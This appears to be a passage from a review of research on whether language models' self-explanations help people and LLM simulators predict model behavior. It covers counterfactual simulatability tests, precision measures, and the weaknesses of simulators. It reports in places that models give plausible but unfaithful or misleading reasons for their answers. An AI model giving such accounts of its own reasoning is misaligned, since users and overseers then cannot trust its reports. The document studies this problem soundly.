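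The choice of objective test matters too. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether their fat content was above a certain level. The AI's explanations were either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. When people had to predict the AI's answer, they preferred and trusted the similar meals more. When they had to judge the food themselves with the AI's advice, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but were better at noticing the AI's mistakes with the similar meals.

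Buçinca and co-authors warn that tests of predicting an AI's output may not show which explanations lead to better decisions. This matters less for the textbook claim, which is about comprehension. But in the group with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions could correctly describe what those decisions were based on.

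## Language models that explain their own answers

A large language model such as GPT-4 can answer a question and then write a paragraph about why it gave that answer. Most people find this explanation easier to read than a table of coefficients or a chart of Shapley values. But a readable explanation does not make the model itself easy to understand, because nobody can follow the billions of operations behind its answers.

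### Checking an explanation when nobody can trace the model

Xuan and colleagues tested explanations of small models so that they could check each one against the model itself, which nobody can do with a large language model. LIME at least calculates its scores from a model's outputs, whereas a language model explains its answer the same way it produces any other text, and the reasons it gives may not have influenced the answer.

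Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them do something, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls the faithfulness of self-explanations questionable, partly because language models can write coherent but misleading reasons. It also points out that a model asked the same question twice can give different answers with different explanations.

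Suppose the first lender replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses an applicant and gives three missed payments as the reason. The lender can't check this by looking up a coefficient, but it can resubmit the application without the missed payments and see whether the output changes. Counterfactual simulation works the same way and needs only the model's outputs, so researchers can use it on models whose internal workings they can't interpret.

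### Bacon in Casablanca

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted this test to written explanations. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

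The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation should help people predict.
3. People infer the first model's answer to each new question, or say that nothing follows from the explanation.
4. The researchers ask the first model the new questions and compare its answers with the predictions.

The main measure is precision:

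precision = correct predictions / questions for which people could infer an answer

A second measure, generality, increases the more those questions differ from one another. The explanation "humans don't eat meat" applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims don't eat pork."

A prose explanation is less definite than a formula, so people disagreed about what it implied. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some people thought they could use it to predict how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it was no help because it didn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore asked people to judge whether the explanation logically implied an answer, using common sense to fill in missing facts.

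On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, so about one in five answers that seemed to follow from an explanation was wrong. Both models are now several generations old. Chen and colleagues expected chain-of-thought explanations, which the model writes before it answers, to do better than post-hoc ones, which it writes afterwards, but they found no clear difference.

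People's ratings of the explanations' plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (about 0.38). Training a language model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its answers easier to predict.

However, the experiment had no condition without explanations. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered "yes" about BLTs might also have guessed "yes" about pork belly, so precision doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

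### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in confidence

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. They used the same collection of yes-or-no questions and altered each one in seven ways. In three of these, a different language model wrote a new related question. The other four made more controlled changes.

The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. They then repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They had to choose "yes" or "no", even if they had no idea, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

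| How the question changed | Example of an altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | Whether Mount Fuji's peak would still be above water if the sea rose by 4,000 meters | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
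| A key term replaced | "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" (originally "a car") | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity word changed | "Do some birds fly?" (originally "all birds") | 82% | 84% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, or from "moderately confident" to above "confident" on the scale's labels. People were still wrong more than a third of the time. When the altered question reversed an assumption, they did worse than guessing both times.

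Participants' notes on how they made each prediction help explain why the average gain was so small. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned a national program that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant concluded that few US students are guaranteed lunch at school, applied this to the altered question, and predicted the answer correctly. Hong and Roth suggest that explanations help when they state a criterion that the model applies again.

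In another case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant wrongly inferred from this that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine the answer to the new question. Hong and Roth describe cases like this in which people abandoned a correct first guess for a wrong one.

The results for people don't support the claim in Hong and Roth's abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. People's accuracy fell for one of the seven kinds of question, stayed the same for another, and rose by one point for a third. Each kind had 100 questions, so the overall gain was about 14 answers in 700. If the two rounds had been independent samples of that size, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than four times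 in ten. This is only a rough guide, because the same people answered the same questions twice. Some of the gain could also come from having a second attempt. In the body of the paper, Hong and Roth call the improvement "modest and uneven", which is closer to what they found. Even a modest benefit is uncertain, though the rise in confidence is much clearer.

### Highlighted sentences and step-by-step reasoning

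In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth also turned feature attributions into written explanations. They had three small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and used an attribution method to find the parts of each passage that most influenced an answer. They then put the results into a fixed template, for example "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentences.

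This study used another language model, GPT-5 mini, instead of human participants to predict how each small model would answer a different question about the same passage. A language model used this way is called an LLM simulator. The table shows how much the explanations raised the share of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, in percentage points, with the range across the three small models.

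| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential single words | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence with its key words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

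The fluent version used the same kind of evidence as the templates but helped much less than a quoted sentence. Adding the most important words to the quoted sentence also made it less helpful. Both results are evidence against judging explanations by how well they read or how much they contain.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most by far, although it had shown no clear advantage in the two earlier studies. One likely reason is that it can reveal facts about the passage. In one example, the simulator could learn from the reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so the simulator could infer that the passage contained no answer, and it correctly predicted that the small model would give none.

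Hong and Roth tested this by giving the simulator one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from the Llama model raised the simulator's rate of exact predictions by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. Information about the passage helps a simulator predict the answers of any model that reads the passage competently, but it does little to explain why a particular model gave its answer.

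### Longer answers, and people who check them

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer text, such as news summaries and answers to medical questions. Readers can't predict the exact wording of longer text, so they have to predict what it will contain. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony. The explanations helped more with tasks that depend on a skill than with tasks that depend on knowledge.

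Chen and colleagues had suggested another solution, mixing the model's real output with invented ones and asking people to pick out the real one. The invented outputs would have to conflict with the explanation. If the explanation was that names are important in a summary, for example, the invented summaries should leave names out.

Several newer studies test whether written reasoning helps people judge an answer, rather than whether it helps them understand the model. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), participants checked and corrected a language model's solutions to mathematical problems. One group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the other saw reasoning designed to help users assess it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) concerns how the reasoning is presented to users, such as in a chain,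 tree or graph, and explicitly does not treat it as a faithful record of the model's computation. Sun's thesis includes a study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims.

These studies can show that written reasoning is useful without showing that it makes a prediction easier to understand. For example, someone can find a mistake in a line of the model's algebra, correct the final answer, and still not know how the model would handle the next problem. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) addresses the textbook claim more directly, because its four online studies evaluated how interpretable the reasoning was to people.

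### Can a language model stand in for a person?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and each written explanation needs several follow-up questions, so researchers increasingly use LLM simulators in place of people. *ConSim* (2025) proposed doing this on a large scale to compare explanations of text classifiers. Chen and colleagues had found some support for the idea. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well (0.49) as people agreed with one another (0.50), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

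Hong and Roth's yes-or-no study is less encouraging. They gave two LLM simulators the same kind of task as their human participants, and the explanations appeared to help the simulators far more than the people. Averaged across all the models being explained, accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two for people.

These gains are not comparable, because the simulators could skip questions and people couldn't. Hong and Roth counted every skipped question as a mistake, so an explanation could raise a simulator's score just by making it answer more often. People's scores couldn't rise this way, even if an explanation made them more confident.

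The paper's appendix gives enough detail to separate the two effects. The table shows how well GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, averaged over the seven kinds of question. The last row gives the score GPT-4.1 could expect if it had flipped a coin on every question it skipped.

| GPT-4.1 as simulator | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 64% | 81% |
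| Correct, counting skipped questions as mistakes | 54% | 70% |
| Correct among the questions answered | 84% | 86% |
| Correct, with coin flips for skipped questions | 72% | 79% |

The reported gain is 16 points, but it falls to about seven if coin flips replace the answers GPT-4.1 declined to give. On the questions it chose to answer, accuracy rose by only two points. This probably understates the benefit, because the extra questions it answered with an explanation may have been harder. GPT-4.1 seems to have gained more than people did, but much less than the reported figures suggest.

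The simulators also made different predictions from people. On the questions that both answered, simulator and human agreed 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, compared with the 50% expected from two coin flips. For one kind of question, agreement was as low as 30%. Chen and colleagues may have got a better result because their task was to judge what an explanation logically implies. Hong and Roth's participants had to predict what GPT-4 would say, and could use hunches about the model that a simulator might not share.

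### What simulators gain from self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided the problem of skipped questions by having their simulators answer every one. They tested self-explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read short descriptions of people and answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Five simulators then predicted each model's answer for a case that differed in one or two features, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer.

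Since a simulator that is already right most of the time has less room to improve, the researchers also calculated a normalized gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanations led to perfect predictions, and 0 means they made no difference. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. For Hong and Roth's human participants, the same formula gives (0.634 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 5%. The questions were too different to conclude that simulators use explanations better than people do.

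Some explanations were worse than none. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

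Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations consistently had a higher normalized gain, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. With Claude models, the gain was 30.2% for self-explanations and 28.0% for explanations from other models. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some special access to their own decision-making. But another model could supply most of the useful information without that access, much as one model's reasoning about a passage helped predict the others.

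The benefit also depends on the task. The normalized gain averaged 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behavior and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. Self-explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, did not help any of five simulators. After training meant to improve them, the explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. These explanations contained confident claims about which specific changes would alter the model's behavior, and the claims were often wrong.

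### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A simulator can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the ConSim experiments, which some of them had designed. Their four simulators predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as ones that sorted short biographies by profession or comments by emotion. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts.

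In the most basic condition, a simulator received only the task description, the class names and the text to classify, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. It still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

Poché and colleagues think the simulators were mostly solving the task themselves. A simulator that decides a biography describes a surgeon will often match a classifier doing the same task, even without understanding how the classifier works. But half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so a simulator that always named the true class would score only 50%. A simulator that scores 70% must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably some texts are misleading or ambiguous enough to lead both to the same wrong class.

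Movie reviews gave the clearest evidence. Without explanations, every simulator correctly identified more than 90% of the reviews as positive or negative but matched the classifier only about half the time, because it was classifying the reviews itself instead of simulating the classifier.

The researchers tested three types of explanation: LIME scores, written reasons from another language model, and lists of words that stood for patterns inside the classifier. For three of the simulators, the word lists helped most but generally added only one to three points. The fourth simulator usually did worse with explanations than without them.

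The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little too. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's list for dentists began with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another method listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the person being a dentist. Qwen 3.5, one of the simulators, averaged 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling it to copy the classifier, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its scores.

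Hong and Roth's results for questions with added facts fit this pattern. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers to these questions without a step-by-step explanation, and 83% with one. Anyone told that an animal is a large wild tiger can work out whether it makes a good pet, and can expect GPT-4 to give the same answer.

ConSim hid the class names so that a simulator couldn't succeed just by recognizing a surgeon. If the possible outputs are "Class_0" and "Class_1", the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations which label means what. Poché and colleagues showed that this can reward explanations for merely revealing the names. They invented an explanation that only linked each label to its hidden name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", and gave no information about how the classifier reached its outputs. With Qwen 3.5 as the simulator, it scored two points higher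 than the best real explanation method and 14 points higher than no explanation. Hiding the names in the explanations as well wouldn't fully solve this, because a synonym or description can reveal the same thing.

Poché and colleagues recommend several controls for future tests:

- Use more cases that the classifier gets wrong, because these reveal how it differs from a reader who simply knows the answer.
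- Include an explanation that only leaks the class names. A real method should have to beat it.
- Use several simulators, prefer more capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples to get stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

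The simulators may not have ignored the explanations entirely. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which suggests that simulators use them when they can't easily solve the task alone. The simulators were also small by current standards, with no more than 15 billion parameters (learned weights), and did not reason step by step before answering. A larger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task without one.
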